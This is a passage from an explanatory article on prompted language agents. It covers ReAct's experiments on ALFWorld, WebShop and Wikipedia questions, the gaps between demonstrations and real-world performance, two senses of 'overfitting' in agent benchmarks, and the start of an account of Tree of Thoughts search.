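# Prompted language agents: what they achieve in demonstrations and how they perform in practice

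## What a prompted language agent is

A language agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a website or opening a drawer in a text game. The program carries it out and sends back the result, and the model picks the next action. In a *prompted* language agent, the behaviour comes from the text the model receives and the program around it, rather than from training the model for the task.

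Researchers and hobbyists produced the best-known designs between 2022 and 2024. These include ReAct, which has the model write down its reasoning between actions, and AutoGPT, an open-source program that keeps a model working towards a goal with little supervision. Their makers showed impressive results, sometimes after writing only a few worked examples by hand. People who tried the same designs on other tasks often got much worse results. This shortfall has several separate causes, and people often use the word "overfitting" for more than one of them.

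*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing definitions of agents and treated agency as a matter of degree. Under this view, a system is more of an agent if it operates in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, and lets the model, rather than fixed code, determine more of what happens next.

### Language models, prompts and exemplars

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given "The capital of France is", it will most likely produce "Paris". Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed afterwards unless someone trains it further. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It can be as short as "What is 17 times 3?" or run to many pages of instructions, examples and records of earlier steps.

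An exemplar is a worked example placed in the prompt, such as "cheese: fromage" for translation into French. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested how well it could pick up tasks from exemplars. A prompt might list several English words with their French equivalents, then end with an English word for the model to translate. The researchers called this in-context learning. Unlike training, it changes none of the model's weights, and its effect lasts only as long as the exemplars stay in the prompt. Prompting with a few exemplars is called few-shot prompting, and prompting with an instruction alone is called zero-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

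Exemplars can also show how to reach an answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. When the exemplar gave only the answer, 11, the model wrongly answered 27 to a similar question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the exemplar spelled out the steps (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model also worked in steps and got 9, the right answer. In their tests, the technique helped only in very large models, of around 100 billion weights. In a zero-shot version, described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the prompt adds "Let's think step by step". Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before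 they answer or act, without needing exemplars to prompt it.

### One pass of the agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called the scaffold turns it into an agent by building the prompts, carrying out the actions, storing memory and determining when to stop.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a text game in which the task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The scaffold first builds a prompt from a short instruction, two exemplars of solved games, a description of the room and the task. The model reads the prompt and writes an action, "go to cabinet 1". The scaffold passes the action to the game, which returns the observation that the cabinet holds a cloth, some soap and a soap bottle. The scaffold adds the action and the observation to the end of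 the prompt and queries the model again. Because the prompt now shows that the spray bottle is not in cabinet 1, the model can try cabinet 2, take the spray bottle it finds there, go to the toilet and put the bottle on it.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Its choice depends on the context

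$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is everything it has observed and done so far. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each action in that context. In a prompted agent the policy is simply the unchanged language model, reading $c_t$ as text underneath its instructions and exemplars. Only the record changes from one step to the next, and a mistaken action stays in it along with the useful ones.

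The model may also write a thought, which is text for its own later use, such as a note that spray bottles are often in cabinets. A thought does not change the environment, but it becomes part of the record and can influence later actions.

Commercial agents still work this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the record can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex therefore replaces a long record with a shorter one.

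The scaffold can greatly affect the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. The model solved 63.5% of them in a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. For this reason, an "agent" in a table of results usually means a pairing of model and scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counts 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

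### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. According to Brown and colleagues, this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. What the model learns is stored in its weights. A prompt needs only a handful of examples, and anyone can change it by editing the text.

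Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used published results to compare how much computation fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding require. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation of the original training, while prompting and scaffolding took no training computation but increased the computation needed each time the model runs. Chain-of-thought prompting used about 10 times as much per answer, by their estimate, and one elaborate coding agent used about 80 times as much.

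Many recent agents combine prompting with further training, which makes it harder to tell what the prompt contributes. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of the general model Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding. In the scaffold used for that training, with each model at its recommended settings, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues, compared with 23.9% for the original model. The advantage disappeared when random sampling was switched off. The prompt's contribution is easier to see in the founding experiments on prompted agents, because their designers mostly left the model unchanged.

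### ALFWorld and WebShop

Two test environments appear often in this literature. Both measure an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes according to the test's automatic check.

ALFWorld is a household in text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built it to mirror an existing visual simulator, so that an agent could practise in words before acting in a simulated 3D room. Prompted agents generally use only the text half. The agent types commands such as "open" or "take", and a command that fails gets the reply "Nothing happens". The agent learns what a cupboard holds only by going to it. A single game can have more than 50 locations. The tasks come in six types:

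| Task type | A typical goal | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|
| Put | put a spray bottle on the toilet | 24 |
| Clean | wash an apple and put it in the fridge | 31 |
| Heat | heat a potato and put it on the countertop | 23 |
| Cool | cool a tomato and put it on the table | 21 |
| Examine | look at a sheet of paper under a desk lamp | 18 |
| PutTwo | put two pencils in a drawer | 17 |

ALFWorld has 3,553 training games and two test sets. The 140 "seen" games take place in rooms from the training games, and the 134 "unseen" games in new rooms with new layouts. All six task types also occur in training, so "unseen" refers only to the rooms. Each test set has so few games per type that one game changes a type's success rate by 3 to 6 percentage points. Researchers still use ALFWorld. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, has a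 prompt that tells the model to act as a home robot with ten text commands.

WebShop is a simulated online store. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million real products from amazon.com and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions. One of these asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and have puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent can type a search query or choose a button, such as a product, a size or "Buy". Buying ends the attempt, and the environment then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

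$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The price term is either 1 or 0, and $r_{\text{type}}$ falls when the agent buys an entirely different type of product. The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys suitable sneakers for 80 dollars in the wrong colour earns 3/4.

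WebShop results are reported as a task score and a success rate, and mistaking the first for the second makes an agent look much better than it is. The task score is the average reward times 100, so the wrong-coloured sneakers count as 75 in that average. The success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1, so the same sneakers count as a failure. The best agent the WebShop researchers trained had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%, while their human experts reached 82.1 and 59.6%. People could probably do better, since the researchers noted that some of their crowd workers lacked the patience the task requires.

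### Three gaps between a demonstration and everyday use

A demonstration is a single run or benchmark result that an agent's makers or fans chose to show. Performance can differ between a chosen run and the average run, between the designer's benchmark and unfamiliar tasks, and between benchmarks and paid or everyday work. An agent can do well in one of these comparisons and badly in another.

The same agent often does different things on two attempts at the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, ten for each issue in each of twelve set-ups. Each set-up's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was counted, so a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise. The variation remained when random sampling was switched off. Runs tended to diverge within the first few percent of their text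 and then follow different strategies.

The spread is much wider for someone who can choose among attempts. Two measures capture it, known as pass@k and pass^k. Suppose an agent makes $m$ attempts at a task and succeeds in $c$ of them. If someone then draws $k$ of those attempts at random, the chance $A$ that at least one succeeded and the chance $B$ that all of them did are

$$A = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad B = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

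The average of $A$ over all the tasks is pass@k, and the average of $B$ is pass^k. A task that the agent solves in 5 of 10 attempts contributes 251/252 to pass@5 and 1/252 to pass^5, so the same task can look almost certain or almost hopeless depending on the measure. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of issues at least once in five attempts, 34.4% on an average attempt, and 15.5% all five times. For Devstral-2, in the scaffold that suited it, the figures were closer together, at 76.2%, 63.5% and 49.1%, and the spread may be narrower still in stronger models.

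Choosing among prompts has a similar effect. In the ReAct experiments on ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues tried six prompts that used different selections and orderings of examples. The best prompt succeeded on 71% of tasks and the worst on 48%, with an average of 57%.

**From the designer's benchmark to unfamiliar tasks.** Averaging over many runs doesn't show how an agent would do on unfamiliar tasks, because every run may use the same kind of task. A high average on ALFWorld's unseen games shows that an agent copes with new rooms, but not how it would do on a chore outside the benchmark's six types. The gap need not be large. WebShop's trained agents did about as well on the real amazon.com and ebay.com as in the simulation, although the search engines and products differed, but the task was still shopping.

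The usual safeguard is a hold-out set, test tasks that an agent's designers do not see until the final measurement. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the hold-out set should match the claim made about the agent. An agent meant to book flights should be tested on changed versions of a booking site, and an agent meant to handle the web in general should be tested on entirely new tasks. By that standard, they found suitable hold-outs in place or planned for only 5 of 17 agent benchmarks.

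**From benchmarks to paid or everyday work.** No one pays for the goods in WebShop or has to return them. In actual work, costs and the time people spend checking also matter, but benchmarks often leave them out. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, because most forbid human help, whereas a real user can point out a mistake and ask for another try. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A benchmark result can therefore overstate or understate an agent's usefulness, and only evidence from actual use can show which.

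### Two things people call overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting normally means that a model's weights fit its training data too closely, so the model does worse on new data. With prompted agents, people use the word for two other problems.

An agent shows exemplar dependence when it succeeds only if the exemplars closely resemble the task. Verma and colleagues noticed this when they gave a ReAct agent exemplars of placing one object and then asked it to place two. The second task mostly repeats the first, yet performance broke down. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the narrowness lies in how the model uses its prompt. This is a little surprising, because Brown and colleagues had listed a lower risk of learning something too narrow as an advantage of few-shot prompting over fine-tuning.

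Benchmark overfitting is the tuning of an agent to a test's particular tasks, so that its score overstates how it would do on new ones. The designer of a prompted agent can do this in the scaffold's ordinary code. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a table of stored answers could get full marks on many agent benchmarks, which often have only a few hundred tasks. Their real example is STeP, which then led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of popular websites, with a success rate of 35.8%. STeP contained hand-written routines for the kinds of task in the test. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, it added a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues objected that a reader of the leaderboard would take 35.8% as an estimate for web tasks in general. They did not accuse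 the designers of cheating, since STeP's stated purpose was to handle tasks known in advance.

Exemplar dependence and benchmark overfitting call for different tests and remedies. An experimenter can test for exemplar dependence by changing the exemplars while keeping the test tasks, and for benchmark overfitting by changing the tasks while keeping the agent. Better-matched exemplars may fix exemplar dependence, but they will not fix overfitting such as a hard-coded web address.

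Some cases fall between the two. ReAct used exemplars written separately for each of ALFWorld's six task types, and gave the agent the pair that matched each game. The exemplars came from the training games, so no test game appeared in the prompt, but they covered exactly the test's task types. This is reasonable for a user whose chores fall into the same six types, but anyone else would have to write new exemplars first.

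## ReAct: the designers' own experiments

Before 2022, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned at length but could not look anything up. Agents for text games and websites could, but they usually issued one command after another without reasoning in between. ReAct combines reasoning and acting in one prompt. Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, tested it on ALFWorld, WebShop and two benchmarks that draw on Wikipedia. Their main model was PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They changed the weights only in one set of experiments, on smaller versions of the model.

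### Thoughts as actions

An ordinary agent picks each action from a set $A$ that the environment accepts, such as "open fridge 1". ReAct enlarges this set to

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible piece of text. A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ leaves the environment unchanged, so the new context is simply

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

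Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn useful thoughts from scratch. ReAct therefore relies on a model that has already learned from its training text what sensible reasoning looks like. The exemplars show the model how to use thoughts to break a goal into steps, guess where an object is likely to be, or note which step comes next. In the Wikipedia tasks, a thought comes before every action. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where a run can take dozens of actions, the model writes thoughts less often and determines when to write them.

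### One ALFWorld game, line by line

In one game that Yao and colleagues published in full, the ReAct agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It finished in 21 lines, five of which were thoughts.

| Line | What the model wrote | What the game returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, put it on a countertop | "OK" |
| 2 | Thought: a list of likely places for a knife, starting with cabinet 1 | "OK" |
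| 3–8 | Go to cabinets 1 to 6 in turn | A bowl, a glass bottle and a mug in three of them; the other three are closed |
| 9–11 | Go to drawers 1 to 3 | All closed |
| 12 | Go to countertop 1 | A lettuce, a mug, a pepper shaker and a spoon |
| 13 | Go to countertop 2 | Seven objects, including a knife |
| 14 | Thought: found a knife, take it next | "OK" |
| 15 | Take the knife | Confirmation |
| 16 | Thought: have the knife, go to the sink and clean it next | "OK" |
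| 17 | Go to the sink | A fork, a lettuce and a spatula |
| 18 | Clean the knife | Confirmation |
| 19 | Thought: the knife is clean, put it on countertop 1 next | "OK" |
| 20 | Go to countertop 1 | The same four objects as before |
| 21 | Put the knife on countertop 1 | Confirmation |

The agent was a little lucky. It walked past three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening them, so it would have missed a knife if one had been inside.

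An action-only agent, given the same exemplars without the thoughts, played the same game. It found the knife sooner and picked it up with its third command. It then went to countertop 1 and tried to clean the knife there, although the sink was elsewhere. The game replied "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same cycle of six commands until the end of the record. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought like the one on line 16 would have prevented this failure.

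That explanation fits this game, but thoughts can also mislead an agent. A third agent needed to find a knife and clean it, but wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife". It put the dirty knife on the countertop and then repeated the command to put it there.

### The prompts

For each of ALFWorld's six task types, Yao and colleagues chose three training games at random and wrote out a solution to each, including thoughts. Each prompt contained two of the three solutions, in either order, which gives six possible prompts per task type. The examples matched the task type, so the agent's prompt in the knife game included two cleaning games solved from start to finish.

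The resemblance can be very close. In one of the published exemplars for cleaning games, the agent puts a clean lettuce on a dining table. Its thoughts follow the same sequence as those in the knife game, in almost the same words. For example, when the agent in the knife game found the object, it wrote "Now I find a knife (1). Next, I need to take it." The exemplar has the same text with "lettuce" instead of "knife". The model got its plan from the exemplar, though it still had to adapt the search to a new kitchen.

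For the action-only comparison, Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the same solutions. This is a fair design, since any lucky choice of games helps both agents. (The printed sample of an action-only prompt still contains one thought, apparently by oversight.)

### Results on ALFWorld

All the prompted agents used greedy decoding, meaning the model always picks the most probable next word. The trained agent in the comparison was BUTLER, which Shridhar and colleagues had trained to imitate about 100,000 expert solutions per task type.

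| Agent | Average success rate on the 134 unseen games | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57% | 71% (of six prompts) |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 48% | 53% (of six prompts) |
| Action-only | about 35% | 45% (of six prompts) |
| BUTLER (trained) | not given | 37% (of eight runs) |

The headline claim of a 34-percentage-point gain over trained agents compares the best of six ReAct prompts (71%) with the best of eight BUTLER training runs (37%). Someone who wrote a single pair of exemplars per task type should expect a result nearer 57%, still 20 points above BUTLER's best. Even ReAct's worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best results of BUTLER and the action-only agent.

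However, BUTLER was not the strongest trained agent available. The ReAct paper mentions in a footnote that in 2021 Micheli and Fleuret got much better results than BUTLER's by fine-tuning GPT-2, a much smaller model, on 3,553 games. Yao and colleagues left this agent out of their comparison because it had trained on all six task types together, while they handled each type separately.

The action-only average in the table is inferred. Yao and colleagues report that ReAct's success rate was 33% to 90% higher in relative terms than the action-only agent's, depending on the prompt, and 62% higher on average. With ReAct at 57%, the action-only average would be roughly 35%.

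ReAct's lead over the action-only agent shrinks from 26 points to 12 when each agent is scored with its best exemplars for each task type. ReAct's best results for the six types add up to 101 of the 134 games, or 75%. This is more than its overall best of 71%, so the results must come from different prompts for different types. On the same basis, the action-only agent solved 85 games, or 63%. Choosing prompts by their test results inflates both scores, but the smaller lead suggests that part of the thoughts' benefit was protection against an unlucky choice of exemplars.

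Yao and colleagues used the agent with restricted thoughts to test whether the content of the thoughts matters. They modelled it on Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system. It could use its thoughts only to restate the goal or the current step, not to work out when a step was finished or where an object might be. It did worse than ReAct on five of the six task types but better on cleaning, where its best prompt reached 68% against ReAct's 58%.

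Yao and colleagues described ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt. Its lead over the action-only agent appeared with all six prompts, but its success rate was not robust, differing by 23 points between the best and the worst prompt. All six prompts used exemplars of the right task type, so the experiment did not test how ReAct performs when the exemplars fit less well. Verma and colleagues later tested this, and challenged the idea that the thoughts explain ReAct's success.

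The best prompt also worked with another model. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions solved 78% of the same games using it.

### Results on WebShop

For WebShop, the prompt contained a single exemplar, which shows the purchase of a three-ounce bottle of citrus deodorant. On 500 test instructions, ReAct had a success rate of 40.0%, compared with 30.1% for the action-only agent and 29.1% for the better of two trained agents. Human experts reached 59.6%. With 500 instructions, a 10-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but each agent was tested with only one prompt.

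In a published example, two agents were told to buy a sixteen-pack of freeze-dried apple cinnamon banana chips for under 50 dollars. The action-only agent clicked on the first search result, strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, bought it, and earned a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent first compared three results in a written thought and ruled out two. It then opened the remaining one, chose the right flavour and pack size, and earned the full reward of 1.

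The agent's last thought before buying named a pack of 6, but it then clicked on the pack of 16, which was the right choice. One slip like this proves little, but it shows that an agent's actions need not follow from its written reasoning.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, ran ReAct on WebShop again with newer models, also on 500 instructions. Success rates were lower, at 19.8% with GPT-3.5 and 35.2% with GPT-4. They observed that the agent tended to buy before it had looked at enough products. Their own scaffold, which opens all ten or so search results before choosing, reached 55.6% with GPT-4. Because they were designing a competing system, they had no incentive to get the best results from ReAct, so their figures for it may be too low.

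### Results on Wikipedia questions

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require information from at least two Wikipedia passages. One question is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. A ReAct exemplar shows how to answer it by looking up the orogeny, finding that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, and then looking up the High Plains. FEVER is a set of claims that the agent must mark as supported, refuted or undecidable.

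The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. A search returned only the first five sentences of the page. Yao and colleagues chose this weak tool so that the model would have to reason about what to search for.

| Method with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact matches | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
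| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Action-only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, falling back on the majority answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority answer, falling back on ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than both chain-of-thought prompting and asking for the answer directly, so access to Wikipedia brought no net gain. Looking things up helped on FEVER, where a single detail such as a date can determine whether a claim is true.

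The best prompted results came from two simple combinations of ReAct with voting among several chain-of-thought answers. One ran ReAct first and used the most common chain-of-thought answer if ReAct had not finished within a fixed number of steps. The other used the most common answer unless fewer than half of the answers agreed, in which case it ran ReAct. Both scored far below systems trained for the task.

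Stronger models have not removed this weakness. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) gave ReAct agents 55 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4o answered 29% correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 44%.

### Why the agent failed

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, 50 correct and 50 incorrect for each of ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. These errors include loops in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, which they suspected was partly due to greedy decoding. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful and the agent had trouble recovering.

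ReAct's advantage over chain-of-thought prompting was factual accuracy. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none of those with ReAct. Among the correct answers, 14% of the chain-of-thought runs contained invented material, against 6% for ReAct. In one of those ReAct runs, the agent correctly answered which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first, although it had read about a district of Venice and recalled a 2013 film instead of the games.

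In the remaining 29% of ReAct's failures, the answer was right but did not match the stored answer word for word, for example "Israeli" instead of "Israel-American". ReAct's true success rate on HotpotQA was therefore higher than the measured 27.4%. The score for chain-of-thought prompting was also too low, since 28% of its failures were of this kind.

Two years later, Kim and colleagues observed the same loops and found that the agent sometimes stopped before it had all the information it needed. Adding instructions against both problems raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 61.5% to 62.5% on HotpotQA's comparison questions and from 68.6% to 72.5% on a film recommendation task.

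### Training on successful runs

ReAct prompting depended on a very large model. When Yao and colleagues compared four methods on HotpotQA using the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct did worst, behind even a plain request for an answer. They concluded that small models struggle to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

Fine-tuning reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the right answer and trained the smaller models to reproduce them, including the thoughts. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter one. Training on answers alone helped much less, probably because it taught the models to memorise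 facts instead of looking them up.

Yao and colleagues also saw prompting in general as limited, because complex tasks need more examples, which soon exceed the length of text a model can take in. They expected more human-written training data and reinforcement learning to produce stronger agents.

### ALFWorld and WebShop scores in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later progress on these two benchmarks came from training. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. During training, the agent first started near the end of successful runs, and the starting point was then moved back step by step. The trained agent solved 96.1% of its ALFWorld games and 82.6% of its WebShop tasks, the latter well above the human experts' rate. With ReAct prompting and no training, the same model scored 31.2% and 19.5%.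 With another training method, *TAPO* (2026), it reached 77.9% on WebShop.

Prompted agents can match the trained ones on ALFWorld if their scaffold is tuned. In *HarnessX* (2026), one language model read the records of another model's runs and rewrote its prompts, tools and control code over several rounds. GPT-5.4 rose from 76.9% to 97.8% on ALFWorld, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 97.0%. These figures are high partly because a game counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and the final score came from the best round. The tuning also used the same tasks as the measurement, so overfitting may explain part of the gain.

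Results for ordinary ReAct prompting vary widely. With GPT-5.4-mini, *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports 95.8% on the simplest ALFWorld tasks and 0% on both cleaning and examining. A model this capable probably failed every cleaning task because of a problem with the prompt or the command format. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) has no ReAct score for DeepSeek-R1 because the model kept writing commands that the game did not recognise. Yet Zhou and colleagues got 83.6% from DeepSeek-R1 with ReAct on a sample of 55 games.

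Thoughts also seem to help newer models less. In *SGG-ReflAct* (2026), GPT-4o solved 80.6% of the 134 games with ReAct and 78.4% without thoughts, a difference of three games.

| Model and method | Prompted or trained | ALFWorld | WebShop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, ReAct, best prompt | Prompted | 71% | 40.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, ReAct, 55 tasks each | Prompted | 89.1% | 81.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
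| GPT-4o, ReAct | Prompted | 80.6% | – | *SGG-ReflAct* |
| GPT-4o, plain prompting | Prompted | 48.0% | 23.7% | Du and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | Prompted | 38.8% | – | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
| GPT-5.4, tuned scaffold, two attempts | Prompted | 97.8% | 73.0% | *HarnessX* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tuned scaffold, two attempts | Prompted | 94.8% | 76.0% | *HarnessX* |
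| Qwen2.5-7B, ReAct | Prompted | 31.2% | 19.5% | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | Trained | 96.1% | 82.6% | Du and colleagues |

Reported scores for GPT-4o alone range from 48% to 89% on ALFWorld and from 24% to 82% on WebShop, so small differences between papers mean very little. The papers also use different test sets. ReAct's designers used the 134 games in unseen rooms and 500 shopping instructions. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses rooms that also occur in training. *G-Skill* (2026) uses 140 games in such rooms and only 64 shopping tasks.

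There is also some doubt about what a high ALFWorld score proves. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a short script that uses no language model. The script searches places in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually lay in the training games. Once it has the object, it follows a fixed routine for the task type. It solved all 134 unseen games, averaging fewer than ten steps.

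For many trained agents, the scaffold also adds a list of currently possible actions to the prompt at every step. If the list includes "take bowl 1", the agent can infer that there is a bowl. When Chen and Chen blanked out every observation for one trained agent, it still solved 74.6% of the games, down from 91.8%. When they also added false "take" actions to the list, its success rate fell to 23.9%. ReAct's prompts in 2022 contained no such list, so the agent had to read the observations to find anything. But its exemplars did supply a routine for each task type, and the script achieved its perfect score in ALFWorld with such routines and a sensible search order.

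## Tree of Thoughts: search over partial solutions

A ReAct agent follows a single line of thoughts and actions. If it starts badly, it cannot return to an earlier point and take a different path. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that explores several lines at once and drops those that look unpromising. The idea of problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions goes back to Newell, Shaw and Simon in the 1950s. Most later search programs used hand-written rules or a trained model to choose between branches, whereas Tree of Thoughts prompts an ordinary language model to choose.

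### Four design choices

A designer starts by splitting solutions into steps, which Yao and colleagues call thoughts. A step should be small enough for the model to suggest several good alternatives, but large enough for it to judge whether each one helps. In their experiments a step was a line of arithmetic, a word in a crossword or a plan for a piece of writing. The partial solution after $i$ steps is

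$$s = [x, z_1, \ldots, z_i],$$

where $x$ is the problem and each $z$ is a step.

The designer then decides how the model should suggest next steps. The model can answer the same prompt several times independently, which gives enough variety when a step is as long as a paragraph. With short steps, these answers would often be the same, so asking for a list of different suggestions in one answer works better.

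The model also has to rate the partial solutions. It can rate each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare several and vote for the best. Voting suits tasks like writing, where a plan is hard to score on its own. The scaffold can sample several ratings and combine them. Yao and colleagues argue that the ratings need only be roughly right.

The remaining choice is the order of the search. Depth-first search follows the most promising line until it reaches an answer or the rating falls too low, then backs up and tries the next option. Breadth-first search moves several partial solutions forward together. If it keeps the best $b$ candidates and a solution has $T$ steps, it works like this:

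1. Start with the bare problem as the only partial solution.
2. Ask the model for possible next steps from each partial solution, and add each suggestion to a copy of it.
3. Ask the model to rate all the extended partial solutions.
4. Keep the $b$ with the highest ratings and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the partial solutions have $T$ steps.
6. Have the model write out an answer from the best one.

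### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Each step combines two numbers into one, so every solution has three steps. The table shows how a search might go for 4, 9, 10 and 13 if it kept two candidates at a time and the model rated them correctly.

| Step | Numbers available | Proposal | Numbers left | Rating | Outcome |
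|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Sure | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | Discarded |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | Impossible | Discarded |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Sure | Kept |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Impossible | Discarded |
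| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Sure | Kept |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | Impossible | Discarded |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Sure | Kept |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 | Impossible | Discarded |

The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. To rate 4, 4 and 10, the model tries a few ways of continuing and may notice that 4 × (10 − 4) works. If it misses this, it can still answer "maybe", which may be enough to keep the branch alive. (The same puzzle appears with its solution among the exemplars in a prompt printed in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), so a model given that prompt would not need to search for it.)

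A model that writes its solution in one go has no such protection. If it begins with 4 + 9, it can no longer solve the puzzle. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had failed by the end of the first step.

The main Tree of Thoughts experiment, run in May 2023, used 100 puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. These were numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. The model rated each candidate three times.

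| Method with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% |
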